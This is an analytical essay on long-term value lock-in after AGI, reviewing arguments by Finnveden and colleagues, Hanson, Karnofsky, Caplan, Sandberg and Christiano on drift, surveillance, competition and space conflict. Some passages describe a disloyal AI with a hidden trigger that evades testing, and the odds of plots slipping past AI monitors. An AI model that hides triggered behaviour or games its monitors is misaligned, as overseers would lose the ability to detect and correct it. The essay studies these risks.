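People's values change as they grow older, when they are starving, and when their friends disapprove of them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that these tendencies evolved because they were useful to our ancestors, and that engineers who understood how an AI's goals form could leave most of them out. But people also change their values when they learn facts or hear arguments, and any useful mind would have to learn facts and hear arguments too.

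If an AGI's values are spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, as human values seem to be, nobody could be sure that a new experience would leave them unchanged. If its goals were instead stored in a separate file that learning never changed, an institution could protect that file and let the rest of the mind change freely.

Even a goal stored in a separate file would have to refer to things in the world. For example, a mind might have the job of preserving the rule of one person, one vote. If people became able to make a thousand copies of themselves just before an election, the wording of the goal would stay the same, but the mind would have to decide what counts as a "person". Two honest copies of the mind might decide differently.

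Drift is then hard to tell from a sensible response to new information. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some signs of drift. The better-informed mind might openly contradict a value that the original had stated clearly. Or the original, given a short, accurate summary of what its successor now wants, might be confident that the successor has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Copies might also reach different verdicts depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, even though they agree that the order shouldn't matter.

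### How an institution might catch drift

For an important decision, the institution could consult many fresh copies of the mind that stores its original values. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving each copy a different summary of the case, with the evidence in a different order, then having them compare their conclusions. Some copies could also advise on what the others should hear. If all the copies agreed, the institution would have some reason to think the verdict came from its values rather than from how someone presented the case.

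Everyday work would need less elaborate checks. The institution could regularly return a worker to a state that it had tested thoroughly, which would leave little time for drift. Some jobs, such as research, require long experience. A researcher could keep that experience while copies who had spent much less time on the subject approved each new idea or design. They might not understand everything, but they could stop anything that looked dangerous. (Many of these methods would be seriously wrong if someone used them on human minds, and possibly on AI minds too.)

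Present-day language models already work a little like this. Developers normally fix a model's internal numbers at the end of training and use the same numbers in every conversation. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves it, so resets are easy and routine. But developers also keep retraining and replacing their models to make them more useful, so nobody is trying to hold one set of values fixed for long. Experiments on how firmly a model holds its trained values cover days or weeks of use at most, so they can't show whether a mind that kept learning for thousands of years would still want the same things.

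Voting could deal with random drift. If each of a hundred copies had a small, independent chance of drifting, the majority would nearly always keep the original values. Voting does much less against an argument that would persuade all of them, because copies of one mind have the same weaknesses. Suppose a civilisation wants to create as much happiness as possible, and someone presents a clever but mistaken argument that a new kind of mind is twice as happy. If every copy makes the same mistake in judging the argument, they could vote unanimously to fill the galaxy with something worthless. Bringing in fresh copies wouldn't help, since they would make the same mistake.

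Testing has a similar gap. Testers could put copies of a worker through simulated crises, but they couldn't simulate an event they were unable to produce. For example, a disloyal mind could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular huge number. The mind could quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them can be practically impossible, so its testers could never have included them in a test.

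To close this gap, the institution could put a mind under supervision whenever it met something the testers couldn't have simulated. It could also try to read the mind's thoughts directly. Finnveden and colleagues mention a team at OpenAI that, with a lot of work, understood a small part of a neural network in great detail. Human researchers couldn't do this for a whole large network, but many copies of an AGI might. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop highly transparent AGI.

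Sometimes the checks would give no clear answer. Less-informed copies might reject the conclusions of better-informed ones, unable to tell whether those copies had been corrupted or had simply understood something. A cautious institution could choose a poor but safe option and keep everyone away from the troublesome argument from then on. It could even ban philosophy, or stop all technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up.

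If an institution stopped developing technology too early in order to preserve its values, it might never leave the Earth, where the ageing Sun will kill all complex life in one to two billion years. Philosophy and technology might also be hard to separate, because using a new technology safely often means deciding what one values. An institution that banned philosophy would also have no way to discover that its original values were a mistake.

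Finnveden and colleagues accept that careful reflection might eventually lead all institutions that kept doing philosophy to similar conclusions, for example if there are moral facts to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could keep a wide variety of values fixed.

### Does immortality make anything stable?

Hanson thinks that living forever would do little to keep a mind's values the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he writes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any human and still change a great deal. He gives computer software as another example, saying that it is immortal but "consistently rots".

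An old program stops working properly, even if it is copied perfectly, because the operating system, file formats and other programs around it have changed. Programmers then patch it, and after enough patches it may do something very different from what its first author intended. Firms have the same difficulty. A commenter on Hanson's post describes how founders leave, the secrets of their success get lost or diluted, and the firm becomes arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent.

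An institution of digital minds could solve part of this. Its founders, or copies of them, would never have to leave, and it could store its secrets exactly. If it controlled the whole world, it could also keep its surroundings from changing. Hanson's comparison therefore applies much more strongly to an institution that has to keep adapting, because it wants progress or has rivals, than to one that is prepared to stagnate.

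Hanson also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module. That would be a serious problem for any plan to write a goal into an AI once and leave it there. It matters less for the proposal by Finnveden and colleagues, who designed their judges, resets and supervisors for minds that mix values with knowledge. By their reasoning, lock-in would still be possible if Hanson is right, but the institution would have to maintain those safeguards for as long as it lasted.

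In a later post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson considers digital minds that are modelled on humans and take their norms from their own culture. If they inherited our mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for people who campaign for it, he sees no reason for their cultures to drift at a very different rate from ours, relative to the general pace of events. He expects that pace to be much faster, with an economy that might double every few months.

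Digital minds that run faster would find it harder to keep the same values for millions of years. Minds running a thousand times faster than ours would have a billion years of experience in a million calendar years. If values drift with experience, theirs would have more time to drift. Faster minds could also check each other more often, so the risk need not be a thousand times greater, but the checks would have to work across a billion years of experience.

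Hanson does say that strict human control might prevent digital minds from developing a separate culture, but he expects that control to last only until they revolt. *AGI and Lock-in* depends on similar control lasting indefinitely, exercised by minds that have no wish to revolt. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether engineers can make such minds. Hanson's examples, like his doubts about totalitarian control, apply more strongly to emulations than to designed minds.

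Finnveden and colleagues also think that lock-in would require solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. The minds wouldn't have to be smarter than humans. They could be slow and expensive, since an institution with no serious rivals could ban faster, unaligned ones. And their values would only have to be close to their makers'. A group might reasonably prefer handing power over once, imperfectly, to an AI that keeps it, rather than going through an endless series of imperfect handovers from parents to children.

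### Why earlier regimes fell

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Failures like this seem to be strong evidence against any plan to keep a society the same for millions of years, unless earlier regimes fell for reasons that digital minds would remove. In that case, they would be weak evidence about the fate of a future regime.

Many regimes fell to outsiders. Germany lost a war, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztecs about a century after the empire began. Foreigners can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely given up guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Digital minds don't remove this cause of change, which would go away only if no rivals were left or the remaining ones could no longer do harm.

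Ageing and death are the most obvious cause of changing values that digital minds would remove, but people disagree about how much difference this would make. Caplan thinks it would make an enormous difference. In *What the Future Holds*, he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. He concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that helps totalitarian rulers solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists other technologies that Caplan thinks could help such regimes last, including better surveillance and ways of engineering people's behaviour.

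Contact with freer countries can also make a regime's successors less reliable, according to Caplan. The regime must let them learn from those countries or fall dangerously far behind, but successors who see that foreigners are richer and happier may stop believing in the system they are supposed to inherit.

Sandberg disagrees about ageing. In a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he explained his estimate that a dictator who didn't age would rule for four years longer than the usual twelve or so. He used databases of political leaders to fit a statistical model of how a ruler's chance of losing power changes with age. New dictators face a high risk because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of rivals, stays fairly low for a time and then slowly climbs, partly because they are getting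 old. Most dictators fall to the ambitious people around them. Caplan, however, gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his efforts to become immortal had worked.

These estimates don't conflict as much as they seem to. Sandberg measured how long one person stays in office, while Caplan is mainly interested in what happens to the system afterwards. If a general overthrows a dictator and keeps all his policies, a ruler has lost power but the values haven't changed. Stalin and Mao were also unusual in holding power until they died. An average across all dictators is a poor guide to the rare ones who have already dealt with every rival, and one such ruler would be enough if he governed the whole world.

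Sandberg's result is more reassuring about long-lived humans than about digital minds. If dictators mostly lose power to their own associates, life extension alone wouldn't remove the main danger to a dictator's rule, but replacing those associates with loyal digital minds would.

More recent data leave the role of ageing open. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medical progress is one explanation he examines that would support Caplan, but he also considers whether dictators have found better strategies for holding on to power, which wouldn't support Caplan's view.

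New technology has changed values too. Farming brought people into larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when nearly every important technology exists. Finnveden and colleagues think such changes might stop mattering before then. A technology that suits one side's values can decide a contest between two roughly equal groups, but it is unlikely to help a powerless group overtake one that has nearly everything.

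Rebellion would also become much harder. Some revolts succeed because soldiers or police join them or choose not to stop them. If a regime automated its army and police with loyal digital minds, those forces would not defect. Other revolts succeed even though the army and police stay loyal, but these would fail against a regime with a large enough advantage in strength.

Karnofsky adds that societies keep changing partly because most of today's governments don't want to freeze them, since voters expect governments to make life better. Digital minds wouldn't remove this motive, but Karnofsky suggests that it might fade once science had made most of the improvements it could, and that some government might then decide things were good enough to keep.

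Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the list of causes may be incomplete. They use it only to show that past instability is weak evidence about a society run by digital minds. That seems right, but nobody has observed such a society, and it could have weaknesses of its own.

### What would a dominant institution have to guard against?

Finnveden and colleagues define a dominant institution as one with uncontested military and economic power. They also assume that it can make any number of loyal minds and wants to stay in control. These minds could grow food, produce energy, command the army and run the administration, so nobody else could bring the institution down by going on strike. An opponent would have to actively do something harmful, and the institution could watch for that.

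The most thorough method would be to assign a loyal digital mind to watch each person day and night. In 2022, hardware with about as much computing power as a human brain, and perhaps more, rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. The chips that existed then could run only a few million minds of that size.

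The argument that surveillance would be affordable therefore depends on future progress. The price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. If it fell a hundredfold from its 2022 level, surveillance would cost $7 trillion a year, or about 7% of world output in 2022, and an economy with AGI would probably be much richer. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to far outnumber humans, in which case one watcher per human would take up only a small part of the workforce.

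Disloyal AIs would be harder to monitor than people. A watcher might see everything a much more capable AI did without understanding why it did it. The institution would therefore need to have the best AI in the world, which it might ensure by banning anything better.

The watchers would sometimes make mistakes, but a plot against the whole institution would probably take many suspicious steps. If the watchers had a 90% chance of noticing each step, a five-step plot would escape notice once in 100,000 attempts. A million attempts would still produce about ten successes, and a plotter who found one blind spot might use it at every step. The institution could learn from the plots it discovered, so its defences might improve over time.

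An institution trying to preserve its values might not need to watch everyone so closely. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or a rival military, and from leaving to start a civilisation elsewhere. It might also have to suppress a few ideas if its own minds were vulnerable to them. Otherwise it could let people think and say what they liked, because they couldn't threaten it. It could even let them change the system by voting, while preventing anyone from changing it by force.

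Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity. A world that ran on one institution's software might be vulnerable to a single attack that a more divided world would survive. This is the independence problem again, but with an attacker deliberately looking for a failure that affects every copy.

Natural disasters would be less of a threat. Ord estimates the risk that one destroys civilisation for good at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. Digital minds should do much better. They can't catch biological diseases, and the main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust blocking the sunlight that plants need. A digital civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. To outlast the Sun, it would have to settle other solar systems and take its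 error-corrected goals with it.

### How confident can anyone be?

Lasting longer requires much greater reliability. For an institution to have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, its average risk of fatal failure could be no more than about 1 in 100 million per year. For a trillion years, the limit would be about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could measure risks that small by watching an institution for a few centuries, so any confidence that the risks are low enough has to come from arguments about how the institution works.

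Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that engineers could align AGI and keep it aligned. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to.

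They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long without changing at all. Over billions or trillions of years, it would also need space travel, it might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself, and the universe might behave in ways physicists haven't predicted. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

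The difference between those two figures is reasonable, since the argument for a trillion years assumes that similar minds have no shared flaw they would miss when checking each other. The case for a million years is stronger, but it is strongest for a society that gives up growth, new technology and much of its thinking. Even the 20% is only the probability that such a society is possible once AGI exists. It doesn't include the chance that someone would want to build one and gain enough power to do it.

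Writing on Econlib, Caplan (2008) gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called this a guess, and it covers only one kind of regime over a period much shorter than millions of years.

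## Would competition between societies undo a lock-in?

The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has no serious rivals. It can watch everybody, ban AI that is better than its own and stop inconvenient research, because nobody outside can take advantage of the resulting delay. A society with neighbours has less freedom to do this, because if its precautions slow it down, the neighbours may become strong enough to conquer it, even if its own people and machines never change their values.

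### What would control cost?

Karnofsky's self-resetting virtual environments would let an authoritarian government undo any change it disliked, including its own removal from power. The server might be light years from anyone who would want to interfere.

In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson objects that this treats the virtual world as an afterlife, where nothing people do affects the world that keeps the servers running. He expects ems to do nearly all the work, including building the computers, powering and cooling them, and writing the code. Most would have to work most of the time to survive. A large population that did nothing useful would be a huge expense. Hanson compares supporting one to a billionaire paying people to live on his island and act out a fantasy. Billionaires could do this now, but he knows of none who wants it enough to pay for even a tiny version.

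If the citizens do useful work, resetting them is expensive for a different reason. Hanson expects the em economy to grow by many orders of magnitude, and its equipment and working habits to change constantly. Workers restored from a copy made generations ago would know only their old jobs.

Spying and censorship make a society less productive, though not by as much as resets do. Hanson theorizes that governments fall when people with enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop potential rebels from finding each other. It plants spies and controls schools and news, and it applies these controls even more strictly to the officials who run the system. The spies could have been doing other work, and people who can't get useful news or talk freely do their jobs less well. Foreign contact makes control harder, because citizens can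 escape, plot through outsiders or learn that they are worse off. Hanson thinks many totalitarian governments have already lost to outside competitors in this way.

Hanson makes exceptions for a world government and for a place that takes very few resources to defend, because competitors would not threaten either.

### Do digital minds matter to the argument?

Karnofsky replied in the comments on Hanson's post that rulers can fix some features of a society without crippling it. Modern countries have differed widely in ideology, human rights and the well-being of their citizens while remaining economically and militarily competitive with one another. He suggested that fixing such features might get easier as technology approached its limits. Hanson had already conceded a trivial version, that changing the colour of the emulations' virtual wallpaper would put a society at little disadvantage.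 A permanent ruling family might also be only a small disadvantage if it did not interfere with the engineers. The size of the disadvantage would depend on how many people wanted to remove the family. It could be large for emulations with ordinary human ambitions and close to zero for minds that engineers had designed to approve of the family's rule.

Hanson then argued that digital minds were irrelevant. If lock-in was plausible only under his two exceptions, a world government or easily defended space settlements, then Karnofsky needed to show that one of them was likely, and resettable virtual worlds had no bearing on that. Karnofsky said he didn't follow. In either case, he would worry much more about lock-in with digital technology than without it, because digital tools help people turn momentary power into lasting power.

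Karnofsky is right about this. Safety from foreigners has never been enough to keep a regime in place, since an isolated dictator still ages and depends on his generals. Digital minds also have a role in Hanson's own post. He expects most ems (emulated human minds) to live crowded into one or a few big cities, which he thinks makes a world government more feasible and more likely.

Karnofsky also called the full reset an extreme case. Operators could lose less by resetting the minds but keeping the results of their research. This would preserve written knowledge, but a restored engineer would still need time to learn how people now worked. If operators restored each worker after twenty years of experience, and each then took a year to catch up, the workers would lose about 5% of their working time. The disadvantage relative to Hanson's free society might be even smaller, because ems there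 also retire and younger ones have to learn their jobs. But twenty years also gives a worker plenty of time to change her mind, and more frequent resets would take up more working time.

Controlling workers might not be a competitive disadvantage at all if obedient workers were more productive. Another commenter argued that whoever owned a server could delete a troublesome em and copy a more productive, less fussy one. Hanson replied that ems could move to a different server, so owners would have about as much market power as landlords, which is often very little. In a further comment, someone pointed out that landlords treat reliable tenants well partly because such tenants are hard to replace, and wrote that we would treat dairy cows even worse than we do now if we could photocopy them. If that is right, competition would push server owners to raise output but might do little for ems' freedom.

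Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how much control costs and how long rivals stay dangerous.

### A toy model of falling behind

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a free society's output doubles n times, while a controlled society spends a share s of its growth on control. The controlled society then doubles only (1 − s)n times, so it falls behind by a factor of

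2^n / 2^((1 − s)n) = 2^(ns).

If s is 10%, the free society is 4 times as large after 20 doublings and about 1,000 times as large after 100. If s is 1%, it is only twice as large after 100.

An economy that doubles every 30 years takes 3,000 years to double 100 times. An economy of digital minds that doubled every month would take just over eight years. Digital minds could therefore greatly reduce the resources needed to control a society and still leave that society less time before its rivals overwhelmed it.

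But growth can't go on forever. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so capturing all of it would take about 44 doublings. Capturing the light of another hundred billion stars would take about 37 more. Output could grow further if people learned to do more with the same energy. With s at 10%, the free society would be about 20 times as large as the controlled one after the first stage and about 270 times as large after the second.

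Once growth stops, a society that spends a tenth of its income on spies to maintain control still has a tenth less for everything else, but it no longer falls further behind its rivals each year. Whether it survives then depends on how much stronger an attacker must be to defeat it.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a guess for two star systems at war. Its author thinks an attacker would need about five times the defender's resources, and plausibly twenty. Under the simplest assumption, that each side can put everything it has into the war, a controlled society is safe until its rival reaches that multiple of its size:

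| Share of growth lost to control | Doublings until the rival is 5 times as large | Doublings until the rival is 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 232 | 432 |
| 5% | 46 | 86 |
| 10% | 23 | 43 |
| 30% | 8 | 14 |

If about 81 doublings are available, a regime that gives up 1% of its growth would never become weak enough to conquer, while one that gives up 30% would be in danger very early. If it gives up 5%, the outcome depends on which guess about attack and defence is closer to the truth.

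The model probably exaggerates the gap, because a slower society can copy its rivals' technology. Control also sets a society back most while its economy is growing, so a patient government might let people live freely until growth had nearly stopped, and only then lock in whatever it wanted to keep. Competition would then have delayed the lock-in without preventing it. But after so many years of free debate, there might be nobody in power who still wanted what the original rulers had planned to preserve.

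### Could rivals agree to divide space?

Military competition could end with one power winning. Karnofsky notes that if a single power took control of the Earth after gaining an early lead, it might never face another rival, since nobody has found signs of intelligent life elsewhere.

Several powers could survive by signing a treaty in which each promised never to enter the others' territory. Each could then devote as many resources as it liked to control at home. They might all have good reason to sign, because if their promises were credible, they could avoid the waste of an arms race. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a race to settle the universe with the same structure, in which everyone uses huge amounts of resources to go faster, though they would all rather go slowly.

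This doesn't work with a rival who likes the waste. Carlsmith imagines beings with "locust-like" values, who want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. They would lose nothing they cared about in the race, so they would gain nothing from a treaty.

The powers might also disagree about when to sign. In the toy model, if a controlled society gives up 10% of its growth, its free rival can expect to become four times stronger relative to it by waiting another 20 doublings. The controlled society would want to settle the borders immediately. The free society might still agree to an early treaty if it feared a war in the meantime or wasn't sure it would stay ahead.

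Current law would help little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to divide space among themselves. Its Article II, quoted in *Star Wars* from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, says space is "not subject to national appropriation". Lawyers and companies dispute whether this also stops private firms from claiming territory, and whether anyone may own materials they have extracted. American law already allows companies to mine asteroids, and according to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, nothing in current law prevents one company from surrounding the Sun with solar collectors.

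Within the solar system, a treaty would need to divide the sunlight as well as the planets and asteroids, because someone who placed collectors closer to the Sun could block the light from reaching everyone else's.

Further out, the treaty would be hard to enforce. If settlers 100 light years away broke it, nobody at home would know for a century, and any response would take at least another century to arrive. MacAskill imagines AIs built to obey a treaty, and these could help because each settlement ship could carry its own. They would have to keep obeying it for as long as it was in force. If each of a billion settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away, about a thousand of them would. That might be tolerable if those settlements couldn't conquer their neighbours.

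Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* discusses MacAskill's suggestion of international rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. MacAskill accepts that this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson thinks that central powers strong enough to limit competition between nations could end up fixing everyone's values, and that values would converge much faster under them than under open competition. A treaty organisation able to inspect and punish every member would have much of the power of a world government.

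### Is a settlement easier to hold than to take?

Attackers seem to have the advantage around the Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking all favour them. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg agrees that orbit is dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast, but he says someone on Mars would have months to dodge a missile from the Earth. He concludes that war looks likely at some distances and unlikely at others.

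Two simple calculations show how much distance matters. A laser beam arrives without warning, but its operators have to aim using light that left the target long ago. By the time the beam arrives, their information is twice as old as light's travel time between the two places. A missile can correct its course on the way, but it moves more slowly than light, so defenders who see the launch have time to prepare. For a missile at 90% of the speed of light:

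| Distance | Age of the laser crew's information on impact | Longest possible warning of the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years | 9 years | 6 months |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 11 years |
| Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

At 99% of the speed of light, the warning from Alpha Centauri would be only about 16 days.

The most detailed argument for defence concerns whole galaxies. In *war in space* (2026), Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, whose inhabitants have invented everything useful and can draw on the energy of every star. One side might combine lasers from across its galaxy to direct 10^35 watts at a single target. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so by Wiblin's figures the beam could do it in about a millisecond, though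 he says a few microseconds. The beam could just as easily destroy anything else on a predictable path, including other planets and the collectors around a star. But against billions of habitats that changed course at random, it would nearly always miss.

Missiles could home in on moving habitats, but a defender could use a laser to blind a missile's sensors and nudge it slightly off course, after which it would almost certainly fly on through empty space. Deflecting the missile would take far less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would be even easier to stop, because it would have to brake before it arrived, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain.

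That conclusion is less secure than the points about aiming and warning. A conquered galaxy would keep producing energy for billions of years, so an attacker that won even a ruinous war could eventually recover its losses. Wiblin's argument works only if the attacker is very unlikely to win, and he claims this only when the defender has scattered its people and industry in advance.

Star systems are a harder case because an attacker can predict where the star will be. The figures of five and twenty in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* are for a defender whose solar collectors orbit a star. The post argues that a cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning, so the defender could move its collectors. The defender could also repair damage with fewer resources than a distant enemy would need to inflict it. Even an attacker who destroyed everything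 would have to send ships to occupy the ruins before the survivors rebuilt. These are sensible reasons to favour defence, but they don't establish a particular ratio, and the post presents its ratio as an opinion. The debris and surveillance would also have to stay in place all the time, since a laser could destroy an unprepared system without warning.

New settlements would have little of this protection. The post suggests that the first arrivals might be only a few years ahead of the next, and that building a basic swarm of collectors might take about 20 years. Until then, the two sides would fight ship against ship, which probably favours the attacker.

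Even if mature settlements were safe, societies would still compete to reach unsettled parts of the galaxy first, and a small difference in speed could decide who did. A probe that travels at 91% of the speed of light and leaves ten years after one travelling at 90% will overtake it after about 820 light years, less than 1% of the way across the galaxy. A regime whose controls made its probes even slightly slower might keep everything it had settled but find most of the galaxy already taken.

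Scattering people across space to protect them from outsiders could also make them harder to rule. A government that depends on watching its citizens can't respond quickly to a plot in a habitat fifty light years away. If copies of a loyal designed mind run the habitats, distance is much less of a problem, and it protects the records of the regime's values from a single disaster. Easy defence in space would therefore do much more to help the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe keep a lock-in than it would to help Hanson's human-like ems keep one.

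People disagree about how confident to be that war in space favours defence. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are sure it does. A commenter on his talk puts the probability at about 80%. Sandberg calls the question "very unclear" and says it partly depends on physics. He thinks the solar systems within a galaxy might become easy to reach as travel improves, and that several hostile parties would struggle to share a galaxy.

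Some weapons might also destroy territory without capturing it. The same commenter mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light. If anyone could trigger it, even a group with few resources could threaten everyone, however easy it was to defend territory against conquest.

Defenders might not need an enormous advantage to prevent most wars. Karnofsky argued, in his exchange with Hanson, that a smaller advantage would be enough if it made rivals prefer settling empty space to attacking each other. That seems right while empty space is within reach. Once the good places were taken, rivals would have to choose between attacking and staying at home, and a modest advantage for defenders might no longer be enough.

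### How long until somebody else arrives?

Even a power that ruled all of Earth's descendants might eventually meet aliens. Hanson estimates that this would take roughly a billion years, based on the idea of "grabby aliens".

Sandberg summarises the theory in his interview. A grabby civilisation spreads through space and prevents new intelligent species from appearing wherever it goes. Humans must therefore have evolved somewhere that no such civilisation had yet reached. If evolving intelligence takes many unlikely steps, it should usually happen late, which would put us fairly close to the period when expanding civilisations fill the universe and meet. This would also explain why we haven't seen any. Sandberg likes the theory, but he finds it strange that we live before these huge civilisations if they are going to exist for most of the future. He suggests an answer but isn't convinced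 by it.

The billion-year estimate therefore rests on indirect reasoning from our own position in history. Even if it is right, it leaves time for values to stay fixed for several hundred million years, which would easily count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition. The estimate is a much better objection to claims about tens of billions or trillions of years.

Meeting aliens might not end a lock-in either. Two mature civilisations could decide they would lose more than they gained by fighting, and settle on a border. The regime most at risk would be one that had stopped developing technology early to protect its values. Stopping may be the safest way to last a million years alone, but it would leave the regime badly prepared to meet a civilisation that had kept developing its technology.

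In the very distant future, outside competition may disappear anyway. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant groups of galaxies apart, and Sandberg points out that eventually even light won't be able to cross between them. A regime that still controlled its own group of galaxies by then would face no rivals from outside it.

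## Would competition decide which values survive?

Suppose no group wins outright, and people and machines with many different values keep competing for resources. Some of those values might help their holders grow faster or attract more allies. Given enough time, even a small advantage could leave those holders with nearly everything.

Carlsmith describes a case in which neither side has such an advantage. A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy minds competes with a machine that wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need energy, factories and protection from rivals, so the utilitarian can do everything the machine does. They behave alike until the end, when each turns its resources into what it values.

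Paul Christiano (2019) states the idea more generally in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

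In Christiano's example, unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups and each does as well as the AIs, all hundred groups should end up with the same influence on average. Humans would therefore have 99% of the influence. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

### What follows if everyone can copy the best strategy?

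If every group grows at the same rate, each group's share of the total never changes. The initial distribution of values would then last and shape the long-run future, even if nobody had planned it. A value system that held 3% of the world's resources when the competition began would still hold about 3% of the total, however large that total became.

Growth rates don't have to be exactly equal for this to be roughly true, because growth has to end at some point, perhaps after about 81 doublings of today's energy use. Suppose a minority starts with 1% of all resources and grows slightly faster than everyone else. By the time the majority has doubled 81 times, the minority's share would be:

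| Minority's advantage in growth rate | Its final share |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 73% |

So competition would decide which values survive only if some values are a fairly large handicap, or remain a handicap after growth has ended.

Christiano expects groups to keep pace mainly because most ways of gaining resources don't depend on how the winner will use them. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. He allows that some strategies are harder to copy. If a group gains power by working with people who share its values, a smaller group can't do the same, because it has fewer such people. A parliament might also have obscure rules that happen to favour one side.

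He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can mostly act as if it were. Many of his readers disagreed. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. Finnveden and Kokotajlo both gave 21%.

Christiano considers unsolved AI alignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If people can build very capable AIs but can't choose the AIs' goals, building one is a good strategy only for somebody who happens to share its goals. In the discussion under the essay, Wei Dai argued that people also can't copy a strategy that is too complicated for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to them may go along with their mistakes. Christiano replied that an AI's owner doesn't need to understand the strategy, because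 she could tell her AI to make money and make sure that she stays in control of it. This reply works only if she can trust the AI to do that, which requires solving the alignment problem.

### What does it cost to keep successors loyal?

Copying a rival's strategy is only useful to someone who still has the same values when she can use what she has gained. A person who loves leisure could work as hard as any workaholic for a thousand years and then rest. But during that time she might redesign her own mind several times and hand over much of the work to successors, and by the end neither she nor they might want to rest.

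The main objection in the 2022 forum post that described continuing competition as one of its three futures is that anyone who wants successors with particular values has to spend time checking each new design. Those who would be happy with any powerful successor can skip the checks and grow faster. People already face a mild version of this problem. Some give money away while they are young because they fear they will stop wanting to, although they might have more to give if they waited.

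The post does not conclude that the most careless will win. Somebody who never checks will soon have descendants with little in common with her, so her own values won't spread either. The best strategy is somewhere in between, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| Checks on each new mind | Successors per generation | Share with the original values | Number with the original values |
|---|---|---|---|
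| Thorough | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Quick | 12 | 95% | 11.4 |
| None | 13 | 50% | 6.5 |

After 20 generations, a quickly checked lineage would have about 14 times as many minds with the original values as a thoroughly checked one. But nearly two thirds of the minds in the quickly checked lineage would have other values, so competition would still select among values even if everybody had started out with the same ones.

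The result depends heavily on how much checking reduces the number of successors. If a thorough check allowed 11.5 successors per generation instead of 10, perfect fidelity would win.

Keeping a mind's goal in a separate file would make checks easier, but somebody would still have to confirm that each new mind understood the goal the same way and acted on it. Today's AI systems have no such file, and leaving a component labelled "goal" unchanged wouldn't guarantee that the system kept pursuing the same thing. The orthogonality thesis, which many philosophers and AI researchers accept, says only that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Some of these possible minds may still be much harder to build or check than others.

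Exact copying and direct inspection of thoughts might also make it easier to keep digital minds loyal. The forum post responds that the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe, which suggests that strict control makes a society less competitive. This is fairly weak evidence about digital minds. Societies that tried strict control had to rely on human spies and censors, and Carlsmith points out that the good record of liberal countries covers only about a century and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

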